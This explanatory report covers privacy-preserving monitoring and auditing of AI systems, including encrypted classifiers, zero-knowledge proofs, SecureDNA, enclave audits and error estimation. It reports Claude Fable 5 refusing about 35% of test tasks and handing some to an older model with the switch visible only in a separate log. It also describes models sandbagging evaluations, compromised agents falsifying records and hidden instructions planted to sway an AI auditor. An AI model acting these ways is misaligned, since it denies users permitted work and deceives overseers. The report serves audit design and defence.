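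Suppose a security firm has a list of passwords that thieves are selling, and a bank wants to know whether any of its employees' passwords are on it. Neither will show its passwords to the other. Private set intersection (PSI) can find the passwords they have in common without revealing the others.

In one classic version, both sides turn every password into a number. Each side then chooses a secret exponent, here 3 for the bank and 5 for the firm. Each side raises its numbers to its secret power and sends the results to the other, which raises them to its own. They calculate modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23.

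Say the bank has one password, coded 2, and the firm's list has two, coded 2 and 3.

| Item | After the owner's exponent | After the other side's exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's password, 2 | 2³ = 8 | 8⁵ → 16 |
| Firm's password, 2 | 2⁵ → 9 | 9³ → 16 |
| Firm's password, 3 | 3⁵ → 13 | 13³ → 12 |

The matching passwords both end up as 16 because the order of the exponents makes no difference. Both (2³)⁵ and (2⁵)³ equal 2¹⁵. The firm's other password ends up as 12, so it doesn't match. With numbers this small, the bank could try every possible exponent until it decoded the 13. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can try every exponent in practice.

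If the firm sends the final 16 back, the bank learns that its password is on the list. The firm learns only how many passwords the bank checked. A monitor usually needs the list's owner to get the result instead. Alamati, Branco and colleagues describe a way to do this in *Laconic Private Set Intersection and Applications*. The owner publishes a short hash of the whole list, and the other side sends a short message about its item. The owner learns the item if it is on the list, and nothing otherwise. Apple's 2021 plan for scanning photos also used private set intersection to report matches to the list's owner.

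The results can leak information even if the mathematics is sound. Someone who submits a million guesses learns which of them are on the firm's list, and can submit another million the next day. Operators therefore have to limit how many items each participant can check.

Basic PSI also finds only exact matches. Some newer protocols can match similar items, but they take more computation. At the bank, if the thief had put the four stolen passwords up for sale, PSI might have revealed them before the intruder used them. It could not have recognised the intruder's four requests to the AI model, because nobody would have had those on a list.

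### Searching encrypted traffic

Many organisations pass their internet traffic through a machine called a middlebox, which looks for signs of an attack or for confidential documents on their way out. Encryption hides the traffic from the middlebox, so some organisations have it decrypt everything, which lets whoever runs it read private messages. Sherry, Lan and colleagues (2015), in *BlindBox*, proposed a way to search the traffic without decrypting it:

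1. An organisation that the users and the network's operator both trust writes a list of phrases that indicate an attack.
2. When a connection opens, the middlebox obtains an encrypted version of each phrase, made with a key for that connection. The middlebox never gets the key, and the users never see the phrases.
3. The sender's software encrypts the message as usual. It also splits the text into short pieces and encrypts each piece separately.
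4. The middlebox looks for encrypted pieces that match the encrypted phrases.

Users can choose between two levels of privacy. At the stricter level, the middlebox's operator learns where a listed phrase occurs and almost nothing about the rest. At the other level, a match lets the middlebox decrypt the whole exchange. Sherry and colleagues compare this to "probable cause" in American criminal law, but the comparison holds only if the listed phrases are suspicious. If the list included the word "divorce", the middlebox could decrypt everything the loan officer sent about the client.

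One processor core could inspect 186 megabits of encrypted traffic a second, while standard software for unencrypted traffic peaked at under 100. But opening a connection took up to a minute and a half when there were thousands of phrases to search for.

Later systems shortened this delay but weakened privacy. Wu, Ning and colleagues (2025) report in *PrivBox* that PrivDPI, a 2019 design, didn't protect users if someone took control of the organisation that writes the phrases. They also showed that P2DPI, a 2021 design meant to fix this, had a similar flaw. An organisation under pressure from a government, for example, could create valid encrypted phrases that nobody had agreed to and use them to search the traffic exhaustively.

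In PrivBox, Wu and colleagues split the necessary secrets between the phrase writer and the middlebox, so neither can forge a phrase alone. The sender's software can encrypt about 4,672 pieces a second. If it started a new piece at every character and no piece repeated, a 5,000-character email would take about a second, but a one-megabyte text file would take more than three and a half minutes.

These systems could help the bank look for leaked documents without letting its network staff read everyone's email. They don't hide prompts from an AI provider, because the provider is at one end of the connection and decrypts the prompts to answer them.

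### Running a classifier on encrypted text

A classifier can evaluate text that doesn't match any list, and homomorphic encryption lets a server run one without reading the text. In a very simple form of this encryption, a customer hides the number 5 by adding a secret 100 and hides 7 by adding a secret 200. The server receives only 105 and 207, adds them and returns 312. The customer subtracts the two secrets and gets 12, the sum of 5 and 7. Real schemes also allow multiplication, and the customer can decrypt the result with a single key.

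Recent systems for language models use an encryption scheme called CKKS, which works with approximate numbers. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how it handles a prompt. The customer's software turns the prompt into numbers, encrypts them and keeps the key. The server applies the model's unencrypted weights to the encrypted numbers and returns an encrypted result that only the customer can decrypt.

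Running a language model on encrypted data is slow for two main reasons. CKKS can add and multiply, but a language model also uses functions such as exponentials, so engineers have to replace those with long sums and products that give nearly the same answer. Each multiplication also reduces how many more the encrypted data can undergo, so the server has to restore this capacity regularly with a slow step called bootstrapping.

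*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) and *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) measured how long encrypted models take to run on Nvidia's H100 processors, as did Fan and colleagues.

| Task | One H100 | Eight H100s |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base processes one text (You and colleagues) | 15.0 seconds | 4.94 seconds |
| Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt (You and colleagues) | 94.5 seconds | 25.3 seconds |
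| Llama-3-8B reads a 128-token prompt (Fan and colleagues) | 366.4 seconds | not reported |
| GPT-2 small reads a prompt (Kanpak and Unat) | 4,630 seconds | not reported |
| GPT-2 small writes one token (Kanpak and Unat) | 544 seconds | not reported |

Encryption need not reduce the accuracy of BERT-Base, a small language model from 2018 that engineers often adapt into classifiers. In *Cerium* (2025), an encrypted version scored 69.3% on a standard language test, the same as the ordinary version.

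The encrypted BERT-Base from You and colleagues took 24.6 seconds per text on an A100, an older processor. At the $2 hourly rental price assumed earlier for small classifiers, checking a million texts would cost about $14,000, compared with about $10 for the fastest unencrypted GLiNER Guard model. The bank would need 29 processors running all day to check its 100,000 daily exchanges, at about $1,400 a day. A large bank could afford that, but if it can get a copy of the classifier, it can run it on its own servers for about a dollar a day, also without an outsider seeing the text. The encrypted version makes sense mainly when the classifier's owner refuses to hand it over.

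Encrypting the main AI model as well is still impractical. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, is tiny by current standards, yet at 544 seconds per token, a 100-token reply would take it more than 16 hours, including the time to read the prompt.

Faster processors won't solve another problem with misuse monitors, which is that the customer receives the verdict because the customer holds the key. *Privacy-Preserving Text Inference for Health-Misinformation Classification and Semantic Retrieval* (2026) describes a simple encrypted classifier for false health claims. The server calculates a score, and the customer decrypts it and checks whether it passes the threshold. This works for someone checking whether an article is reliable, but a fraudulent company could discard the flags on its own messages.

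The two sides could split the key so that decrypting anything requires both of them, or give it to a third party that decrypts only the scores. Each arrangement adds someone the customer or the provider has to trust, since whoever can decrypt a score can usually decrypt the text too.

### Proving that a rule was followed

Fan and colleagues assume that the server may try to learn the customer's data but will follow the protocol. A server that broke the protocol could run a different classifier on the encrypted text, and the customer might not notice. A zero-knowledge proof could expose this, because it can show that a calculation was correct without revealing its secret inputs.

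Suppose the security firm's secret exponent is 5. The firm publishes 9, which is 2⁵ modulo 23, and wants to prove that it knows the exponent without revealing it.

1. The firm picks a random number, 7, and sends 2⁷ → 13.
2. The bank picks a random challenge, 2.
3. The firm calculates 7 + 2 × 5 = 17. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so it subtracts 11 and sends 6.
4. The bank checks that 2⁶ equals 13 × 9². Both give 18.

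The random 7 hides the firm's exponent. A cheat who didn't know the exponent could prepare a correct answer to one challenge but not to the others, and so would have a 1 in 11 chance of passing. Real systems have so many possible challenges that a guess has almost no chance of success.

Engineers can prove much longer calculations by breaking them into simple arithmetic steps. For example, the sender of an encrypted message could prove that the text contains none of the phrases on a public list. The network's operator would learn only that the message obeyed the rule.

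An AI provider could use the same technique to show which monitor it had run. It would publish a commitment to its classifier, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and then prove that this classifier produced a particular score for the bank's text. The bank would know that the provider had not switched classifiers for that score, but not whether it had also run a second classifier on the same text.

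The proof also doesn't hide the text from whoever creates it, so an AI provider that proves something to an auditor about the bank's prompts can still read them itself. Creating the proof takes far more computation than running the classifier.

The rule has to be precise enough for a computer to check, such as "contains none of these 500 phrases." "Is not part of an attack" is too vague, but the two sides can agree to accept a classifier's score instead. The proof then shows that the classifier gave that score, which may be wrong.

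### SecureDNA

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly help someone build a dangerous virus, so many of them check orders against lists of known hazards. The orders may contain trade secrets. Parts of the hazard list are also sensitive, because they could draw attention to new threats or help people avoid detection. SecureDNA, a free screening system that a Swiss foundation has run since late 2022, protects both the orders and the hazard list.

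Its designers include Ronald Rivest and Adi Shamir, two of the three inventors of RSA encryption. In Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, they and their co-authors explain how it works:

1. The DNA maker's software cuts each order into short overlapping pieces.
2. It disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to several key servers.
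3. Each key server applies its share of a secret key and returns the result.
4. The software combines the results and removes the disguise, which leaves a keyed hash of each piece.
5. It sends these hashes to a database of hashes made from hazardous sequences with the same key.
6. The database server reports any matches and marks the order as accepted, denied or needing attention.

In the password example, the software disguises a piece coded as 2 by raising it to a random power, 3. It sends the result, 8, to the key server, which raises it to the power of its secret key, 5, and returns the answer modulo 23, which is 16. The software then raises 16 to the power 4 to cancel its own 3, since 3 × 4 = 12 and powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23. This gives the keyed hash, 9, which equals 2⁵ modulo 23. The key server receives only the 8, and the software gets the keyed hash without learning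 the key.

An ordinary hash would not be safe here because the pieces are so short. DNA has four letters, so a piece of 30 letters has 4³⁰ possible versions, or about a billion billion. A thousand computers, each testing a billion versions a second, could get through them all in about two weeks. With a keyed hash, nobody can test a guess without the key servers, which limit how many requests they answer. Several servers must cooperate to use the key, so someone who stole one server's share could not use the key with it alone. The servers also change their shares regularly.

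| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| DNA maker | The customer's order, which it needs to make the DNA, and whether the order matches a hazard |
| Key servers | How many pieces the DNA maker checked |
| Database operator | The order's length, which hashes matched, and possibly whether different customers ordered the same piece |

The database server also signs a dated statement of how many pieces the DNA maker checked and which version of the list it checked them against. A company could show this statement to a regulator without revealing the order. Laboratories permitted to work on dangerous organisms can get an exemption for particular sequences.

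Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million letters of DNA, made up of more than 150,000 genes and shorter sequences that customers had ordered from companies in the United States, Europe and China. It denied about 0.4% of the genes, all of which were closely related to a listed hazard, and flagged none of the 6 million letters that customers had ordered for storing data. These results show that the system raises few false alarms, but not how many disguised hazards it would miss.

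Screening usually took less time than loading a web page. The prototype could check 10 billion letters a year for about $8,000, or less than a tenth of a cent for a 1,000-letter gene. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years.

SecureDNA is fast because it only checks whether hashes are equal. Running an AI classifier on encrypted DNA is far slower. In *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026), processing one encrypted example took 1.86 hours on a single processor.

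### What outside researchers found in SecureDNA

In *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025) examined about 64,000 lines of the system's published code. They did not break the cryptography, but they found a flaw in how the computers identify each other. The servers could not verify who was contacting them, although the DNA maker's software could verify which server it had reached.

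An attacker who controlled a server could therefore pose as an honest DNA maker and use that company's query allowance to learn parts of the hazard list. Sherman and colleagues built a working demonstration of this attack but rated the risk as low, because the attacker would first have to compromise a server or trick a company into connecting to a false one, and the extra queries would eventually attract attention. They also found that nothing tied the database's answers to particular requests. The current version prevented attackers from swapping answers, but a future version that handled connections differently might have allowed it.

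The attack did not reveal customers' orders. Sherman and colleagues concluded that the orders would remain secret even if the ordinary encryption of the connections failed, because the DNA maker's software disguises each piece before sending it.

SecureDNA's developers replied that they rely mainly on monitoring to detect suspicious queries, and that keeping the list secret matters less than it seems because most known hazards are already public. Sherman and colleagues disagreed, pointing out that a much simpler design would be enough if the list didn't need protection. The developers still adopted the researchers' proposed fix in version 1.1.0.

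The monitoring software that the developers rely on is not public, and Sherman and colleagues have not seen it. Outsiders can check the published code, but they have to trust the developers about the part that is supposed to catch repeated queries.

### The lattice results of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results about lattice cryptography that its AI had found. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and some encryption schemes rely on very hard problems about these grids. Designers often use structured lattices, which have extra patterns that make encryption faster. The main result is a way a quantum computer could exploit some of those patterns.

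The results concern homomorphic encryption more than the other methods discussed here. The classic form of PSI and SecureDNA's keyed hashes rely on the difficulty of working backwards from a power to its exponent, which doesn't involve lattices. PrivBox uses similar mathematics. But CKKS relies on a structured-lattice problem called Ring-LWE. CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such discoveries, confirms in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack covers some versions of Ring-LWE.

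The attack's advantage grows with the ring degree, which measures the size of each structured part of the lattice. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that US encryption standards use ring degrees of 256, 512 or 1,024, which are far too small for the attack to help. Homomorphic encryption uses much larger ring degrees. You et al. used 65,536, as did *Cachemir* (2026), another system for encrypted language models.

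Cryptographers had expected the computation needed for an attack to grow roughly like 2 to the power *n*, where *n* is the ring degree. For a fixed number of structured parts, the computation needed for the new method grows roughly like *n* to the power log *n*, or 2 to the power (log₂ *n*)². Raising *n* from 256 to 65,536 makes the expected exponent 256 times larger, but the new method's exponent rises only fourfold, from 64 to 256. A larger ring therefore adds much less security against a quantum computer than its designers expected.

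This formula leaves out constants that can be enormous, so it can't be used to calculate how much computation it would take to break a particular system. For the smallest versions of two US standards, CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is impossible in practice. CIRG didn't mention homomorphic encryption in its assessment, and the other settings used in homomorphic encryption also differ from those of the standards. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems. CIRG does mention separate, slightly faster attacks for ordinary computers that follow from OpenAI's recent work on a different mathematical problem.

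None of these findings breaks CKKS in practice, but CIRG expects the quantum attack to improve. Homomorphic encryption is meant to hide text from a server that has the encrypted copy, and a provider that kept the bank's encrypted prompts could try to decrypt them decades later. For text that must stay secret that long, the bank should ask for a new security estimate before relying on CKKS.

Goldwasser (2026) argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* that such discoveries help designers build stronger systems, and notes that the attack does not weaken cryptography based on unstructured lattices. Goldwasser is a leading cryptographer but also co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells homomorphic encryption products.

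AI companies have also privately told the US government about discoveries that affect some encryption now in use. Goldwasser says that these are separate from the lattice results, and that officials see no immediate and widespread threat. Because the details are secret, outsiders can't tell whether the discoveries affect the mathematics behind PSI or SecureDNA.

### Who controls the secret list

All of these methods can hide the bank's text from the monitor's owner, or at least from an outsider who checks the result, but they don't restrict what the owner looks for. If a government added a banned political slogan to an encrypted list of attack phrases, the middlebox would detect the slogan as efficiently as it detects the attack phrases.

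Encryption can even make such a change harder to notice. Sherry and colleagues hid the phrases from users, partly to stop attackers from avoiding them. They warned that a political dissident should not rely on BlindBox if the government could pressure both the phrase writer and the middlebox operator.

SecureDNA has a similar difficulty. Baum and colleagues designed it so that scientists could add new hazards without showing them to the people who run the servers, or even to each other. That helps keep dangerous knowledge from spreading, but it may also leave nobody able to review the whole list. If someone added a harmless sequence from a rival's secret product, the system would deny customers' orders for it. The system removes entries that match known harmless DNA, but a new commercial sequence might not be in any public collection.

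*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) proposes three ways to make secret lists easier to check. The methods are designed for systems that look for known child abuse images, such as Apple's, whose lists cannot be published.

The first is a certificate that outside groups have approved the list, similar to the safeguard Levy and Robinson suggested. Users can verify, without seeing the list, that the system uses the approved version. The certificate offers little protection unless each group inspects the entries and can refuse to approve them.

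The list's owner can also prove that a particular lawful image is not on the list. For example, a newspaper could ask about a famous war photograph of a naked child and get an answer without learning what the list contains. But people can ask only about images they think of, so this can't rule out an unexpected entry.

The third protocol eventually notifies users if the system wrongly matched one of their images. This would alert people to mistakes they would otherwise never hear about and give the public some evidence of how often the system fails. However, the notice may arrive long after a reviewer has looked at the image.

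Scheffler and colleagues describe their protocols as practical and efficient, but say that technology alone can't fully settle whether people should trust the list or the software that uses it. The software could have a hidden second function, like the face recognition in Jain and colleagues' image scanner.

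## What outside auditors need to see, and who checks them

An audit of an AI model or a safety monitor, like a certificate for a secret list, is only as trustworthy as the outsiders who produce it. To check a company's claims, an auditor has to see things that somebody wants to keep secret, and everyone who relies on the audit has to trust the auditor.

### What an audit may need

Suppose the hypothetical bank hires an auditor to find out whether the AI provider's monitor would detect an intruder with four stolen passwords, and whether anyone uses the monitor to read the bank's text for other reasons. The auditor might ask for any of the following.

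| Material | What an auditor can learn from it | Whose secret it is |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access to the model | How the model answers chosen prompts | Usually nobody's |
| The model's weights | Which abilities lie behind its refusals | The provider's |
| Training data | Whether the model has already seen the test, and whose text it learned from | The provider's, and that of the people who wrote the text |
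| User logs | How the monitor performs on real messages | The users', the customers', and that of anyone they write about |
| The monitor's rules | What the monitor looks for | The provider's |
| Error rates | How often the monitor is wrong | The provider's |
| The test questions | Whether a good score reflects ability or memory | The auditor's |

The provider can choose to reveal its own secrets, but the loan officer's client has never heard of the audit, so they can't consent to a stranger reading about the divorce. A provider could publish error rates without harming users because they contain no private text, but calculating them usually requires reading messages.

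Publishing the monitor's full rules would help customers check its scope, but would also help attackers. An auditor can read the rules under a confidentiality agreement instead, but then the public gets only the auditor's opinion.

Auditors could use a planted intrusion to test detection without exposing any real messages. To find out whether anyone misuses the monitor, they would need its code and a record of everything that had opened the log.

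### Why sending prompts is not enough

Most outsiders can study a commercial AI model only by sending it prompts and reading the replies, which researchers call black-box access. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that serious audits need more. White-box access lets an auditor examine and modify the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access, as they call it, covers the training data, code, documentation and results of the company's own tests.

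Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, so a clean result may mean that they didn't think of the right wording. With access to the model's weights, they can search for failures much more systematically. They can also retrain a copy of the model so that it stops refusing requests, then see what it knows. An auditor who sees only that a request failed can't tell whether the model refused it or a separate filter blocked it.

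Outside testers of Claude Fable 5 had that last problem. *Agents' Last Exam* is a test of long tasks with results that a computer can check. Its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. The system classed science questions as cybersecurity or biology and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, partway through the task. It recorded the switch in a separate log event, not in the reply. A tester who read only the replies would have attributed one model's work to another. The evaluators instead reported separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

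*Notarized Agents* (2026) extends the argument to AI agents, proposing that whoever receives an agent's request should sign a receipt for it. The software that records an agent's actions usually runs inside the agent's own program or on its operator's computers, so a compromised agent could falsify the record. If a bank's payment system signed a receipt for every instruction, an auditor could compare the receipts with the agent's own record. The receipts would not cover anything the agent did without contacting a system that issues them.

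Companies object to white-box access mainly because they can't withdraw a leaked copy of the weights, and a thief could run the model without any monitor. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors could study the weights without taking a copy, either by working on the company's premises or by sending their analysis to an interface that runs it on the weights and returns the results.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that secure hardware could also let auditors run sophisticated evaluations without direct access to the weights. But it lists preventing tampering and leaks of company secrets among the problems still to solve. Even so, the objection about theft is much weaker than it was, at least for tests that an auditor can write down in advance. An auditor who wants to explore the model and follow up surprises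 still needs broad access, and the company decides how much to give.

### The ARC Prize Foundation's private questions

In June 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have left the private questions in Anthropic's log. If a company trains a model on the questions, or on close copies of them, a high score no longer shows that the model can solve unfamiliar puzzles.

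The refusal followed from ARC Prize's general rules, which require zero data retention (ZDR) from every provider whose models it tests. Even with ZDR, the foundation calls the questions "semi-private", because it has to send them to the provider's computers and accepts that some may leak over time. It keeps another set, which only a few trusted parties can access, for its public competition.

The foundation copes with leaks by releasing a new version of the test roughly every year and by comparing scores on its published and semi-private questions. Developers can easily train on the published ones, so if scores on the semi-private ones catch up, a leak may be the reason. This comparison becomes less useful once models get nearly everything right. Fable 5 and many later models score 98.5% on the oldest version, which leaves little room for a gap.

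ARC Prize's *Results* now lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on the first version of the test and 89.2% on the second, along with scores for Fable 5.1 and 5.2. The Fable 5 entry gives the model's release date, 9 June, but no retention terms. Anthropic probably gave the foundation temporary zero data retention (ZDR) or made a separate agreement with it, since the foundation's policy would otherwise have ruled out the test.

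The foundation could refuse because its scores are good publicity and Anthropic could wait for them. A small customer's auditor with a private set of planted intrusions might not have that leverage. If the provider kept the auditor's test for 30 days, its staff could adjust the monitor to catch those intrusions, and the next audit score would improve without the customer being any safer.

### Attestable Audits

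An enclave can keep the company's model and the auditor's questions secret from each other. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built such a system:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test, which consists of a program and a set of questions.
2. An enclave starts and produces an attestation, which the company and the auditor both check.
3. The company encrypts its model so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The auditor does the same with the test.
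4. The enclave runs the test program in a sandbox, a closed-off area where neither the program nor the model can interfere with the rest of the enclave.
5. The enclave signs a statement that contains the score and hashes of the model, the program and the questions. It publishes this statement in a transparency log.
6. Customers later use the model in another enclave, which refuses to load a model whose hash doesn't match the audited one. Each reply comes with signed evidence that connects the prompt, the reply, the model and its score.

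A customer who received a dangerous reply could give that evidence to the regulator to show what the audit had missed.

The prototype ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three standard tests covering knowledge, summarising and toxic replies, with 500 prompts for each. It used Amazon's enclaves, which worked only with ordinary processors (CPUs) and had limited memory, so Schnabl and colleagues compressed the model by storing its weights with less precision.

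| | CPU with enclave | CPU without enclave | GPU without enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on the knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

By the paper's own prices, the audit cost 2.2 times as much in the enclave as on a CPU without one, and about 48 times as much as on a GPU. The paper's introduction gives the GPU figure as 21.7, but that is the ratio between a CPU without an enclave and a GPU. At these speeds, a test that produced 50,000 tokens would take seven and a half hours in the enclave and about four minutes on the GPU.

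These costs are high mostly because there was no GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a protected GPU to cost as little as five times the normal price. Asad and Grunseid later found that well-configured protected GPUs lost only 1–3% of their output, which suggests that even this estimate was too pessimistic. Cost is no longer a good reason to reject this kind of audit, at least for models that fit on the protected hardware.

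A dishonest company could get a better score than it deserved in several ways. The design lets a company submit a compressed model for the audit and deploy the full one. The enclave certifies that the compressed model came from the full one, but it can't certify that they behave alike, and here the compressed model's accuracy was 7.5 percentage points lower than the GPU version's. The company could also train its model on questions similar to those it expected. Schnabl and colleagues cite research showing that models can deliberately underperform in evaluations, which would hide a dangerous ability just as effectively in an enclave.

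Audit scores also depend partly on chance. The same compressed model scored 48.6%, 51.4% and 52.6% in three set-ups without a GPU, because its answers were partly random. If the company and the auditor colluded, they could repeat the audit and publish only the best result.

A dishonest auditor could also write an easy test, and the signature on the result would still be valid. Only the regulator who approves the test could catch this, since customers see only its hash. Stealing the model's weights through the result would be harder, because the weights are billions of bits and a score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has only 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits of information. A long written report could carry much more.

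Anyone who can forge an attestation can fake the whole audit. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each customer can choose which one to trust. This makes a result harder to fake, but it also puts the model and the questions on more machines, and breaking the security of any one of them would reveal both.

The same arrangement could test a monitor. The bank could label 1,000 of its own messages as harmless or suspicious and encrypt them for the enclave, where the provider's secret classifier would run on them. The bank would get the classifier's error rate on its own staff's writing, and the provider would learn nothing about the loan officer's note.

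### Questions with four possible answers

Some audits have no fixed set of questions with correct answers. A customer might want to know whether a provider's code contains an undisclosed way to copy prompts, which requires someone to explore the code and make a judgement. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Antony Rowstron of the British research agency ARIA gives that job to an AI model in an enclave:

1. The company hashes every file that the model may examine and signs the list, so it can't change a file during the audit unnoticed.
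2. The customer or regulator sends the model a question.
3. The model searches and reads the files, with a limit of, for example, 50 requests for each question.
4. It answers only true, false, unsure or error.
5. The company and the enclave both sign a running hash of everything they have exchanged.

The full explanation of each answer goes to the company in encrypted form. The questioner gets a copy but can't decrypt it unless the company cooperates, for example in a court case.

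Each answer has four possible values, so it carries at most two bits. With a limit of 40 questions, the questioner can learn at most 80 bits, which is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit encryption key. Four sessions would allow 320 bits, so the company has to limit the number of sessions as well. The number of bits is also a poor measure of harm, because a single answer to a question like "Does any note mention that this client is getting divorced?" can reveal sensitive information.

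Rowstron tested the system on the published code for 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes. When the system received a random wrong paper, it correctly answered every time that the code did not match the paper and had not produced the paper's results. It also detected that an early draft of Rowstron's own paper described a limit on the number of questions, which the code did not yet implement.

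The system was less consistent on broader questions. Three of them concerned only the code, such as whether it was complete and whether its encryption was correct, so swapping the paper should have made no difference. But 18 of the 63 answers to those questions (29%) changed. The study puts the share at under 20%, apparently because it counts the answers to all five questions. A regulator shouldn't penalise or clear a company on the basis of one such answer.

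The prototype didn't test the hardware protection, because the processor had no suitable enclave and the software only simulated one. It also sent material from the code to Google's Gemini model for analysis. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how well an AI model can audit code, but not about whether it can do so privately.

A dishonest company could hide instructions in its files to persuade the AI auditor to approve them. The design can't prevent this, and Rowstron relies on the signed record to expose it later. The record helps only if someone becomes suspicious and can get the files opened. More simply, the company could submit clean code and run something else. The hashes prove only which files the auditor read, so to check what the company runs, the questioner would also need an attestation from the live system with a matching measurement.

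### Estimating errors without reading the messages

A provider with a ZDR agreement can count the messages its monitor flags, but its staff can't read them to check how many flags are wrong. In *CorrectGuard*, Microsoft researchers Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026) tried to estimate how many are wrong by using a second AI model. They gave this model public examples of a classifier's correct and incorrect decisions, then asked it to judge decisions on messages of a kind it hadn't seen.

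The experiments used 13 public datasets, mostly of harmful requests and attempts to manipulate AI models, with each held back in turn for testing. The table compares the best results from GPT-5.4, which read the messages, with those of a small model that received only scrambled fingerprints of them. To make a fingerprint, software removes personal details, converts the text into 3,072 numbers, keeps only whether each is positive or negative, and adds random errors.

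| Classifier | Share of its decisions that were correct | Accuracy of GPT-5.4 in judging them | Accuracy using only fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 58% | 84% | 59% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 69% | 83% | 72% |

An evaluator that called every decision correct would match the figures in the second column. GPT-5.4 did much better, but the fingerprints added almost nothing for two of the three classifiers. The method therefore works best when it replaces a human reader with software. That satisfies a promise that no staff will read the messages, but not a promise that no additional system will read them.

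The results also show why an auditor would want real traffic. In these tests, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 49% of the messages it should have flagged, although it did well in the comparison by Minko and colleagues. A company could truthfully advertise either result, but the bank couldn't learn from either how the classifier performs on loan officers' notes.

Faulkner and colleagues recommend their method for ranking decisions by how likely they are to be wrong, not for estimating a classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 99% of the bank's 100,000 daily exchanges. If the evaluator catches 70% of the 1,000 mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of the correct decisions, it will report 700 + 9,900 = 10,600 errors, more than ten times the true number. The bank's own staff, who are allowed to read the exchanges, could still use its list of the most doubtful decisions.

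CorrectGuard does not protect against a dishonest company, because it was not designed to. The company could try several evaluators and report only the most flattering result, or leave out a difficult group of customers. Running an agreed evaluator in an enclave would prevent the company from choosing among evaluators, but the auditor would still need evidence that the evaluator had received all the traffic.

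### Secret rules and checkable decisions

A user whose account a provider has suspended may want proof that it applied its normal rules, while the provider wants to keep those rules from attackers. Public agencies that use AI to help score grant applications have a similar problem, because applicants who knew the scoring rules could write for the machine. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes that an enclave produce a signed record of each evaluation. The record contains:

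- hashes of the original application and of the cleaned-up text that the model read
- a measurement of the model, the scoring rules and the instructions
- the model's output
- the time

When the agency adopts its rules, it publishes their hash in a transparency log. An appeals board can later check that the agency used those rules, gave the model the right application and didn't change the score afterwards. The cleaning step removes hidden text that might influence the model, and the record includes a report of anything suspicious.

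The same kind of record could help a suspended user by showing that the provider judged the user's actual message under the rules in force that day, not rules it wrote after a complaint.

Bicakci adds that the record doesn't show that a decision was fair. An agency could apply biased rules consistently and have perfect records. An agency that keeps the official list of approved models and rules also has a conflict of interest, so Bicakci would prefer a regulator or another independent body to hold it. Because AI models can give different answers to the same input, an agency could run the evaluation five times and file the score it liked, unless the log also counted the runs. The paper is a proposal and gives no measurements of speed or cost.

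A zero-knowledge proof could replace the enclave, so nobody would have to trust a chip maker. Bicakci considers this too computationally demanding for large language models, which is true of routine use but less so of a short audit. Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* (2024) that they could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes on a single GPU. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and took seconds to check.

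At the $2 an hour assumed earlier for an Nvidia A100, each proof would cost up to 50 cents. An audit with 500 prompts would cost about $250 and take 125 hours of computing. Proving all of the bank's 100,000 daily exchanges would cost up to $50,000 a day and occupy more than 1,000 GPUs. The leading commercial models are probably much larger, so their proofs would cost more.

The proof shows that a model with a particular commitment produced the answers. The company could commit to a well-behaved model for the audit and serve customers a different one, unless the replies to customers also came with proofs. The company also has to read the auditor's questions to create the proof, so the method would not have helped the ARC Prize Foundation. An enclave can protect both sides' secrets, so it is the better choice for most audits even though it depends on the hardware.

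### What the European Commission can demand

All these designs assume that the company agrees to take part. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose AI models whether or not the company agrees. It can do so to check compliance when the documents a company has supplied are not enough, or to investigate risks that could affect the EU as a whole.

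The Commission can ask for access to a model through its normal interface or by other technical means, including source code. This goes beyond the black-box access that Casper and colleagues criticised. The Commission can also appoint independent experts to examine the model. A company that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

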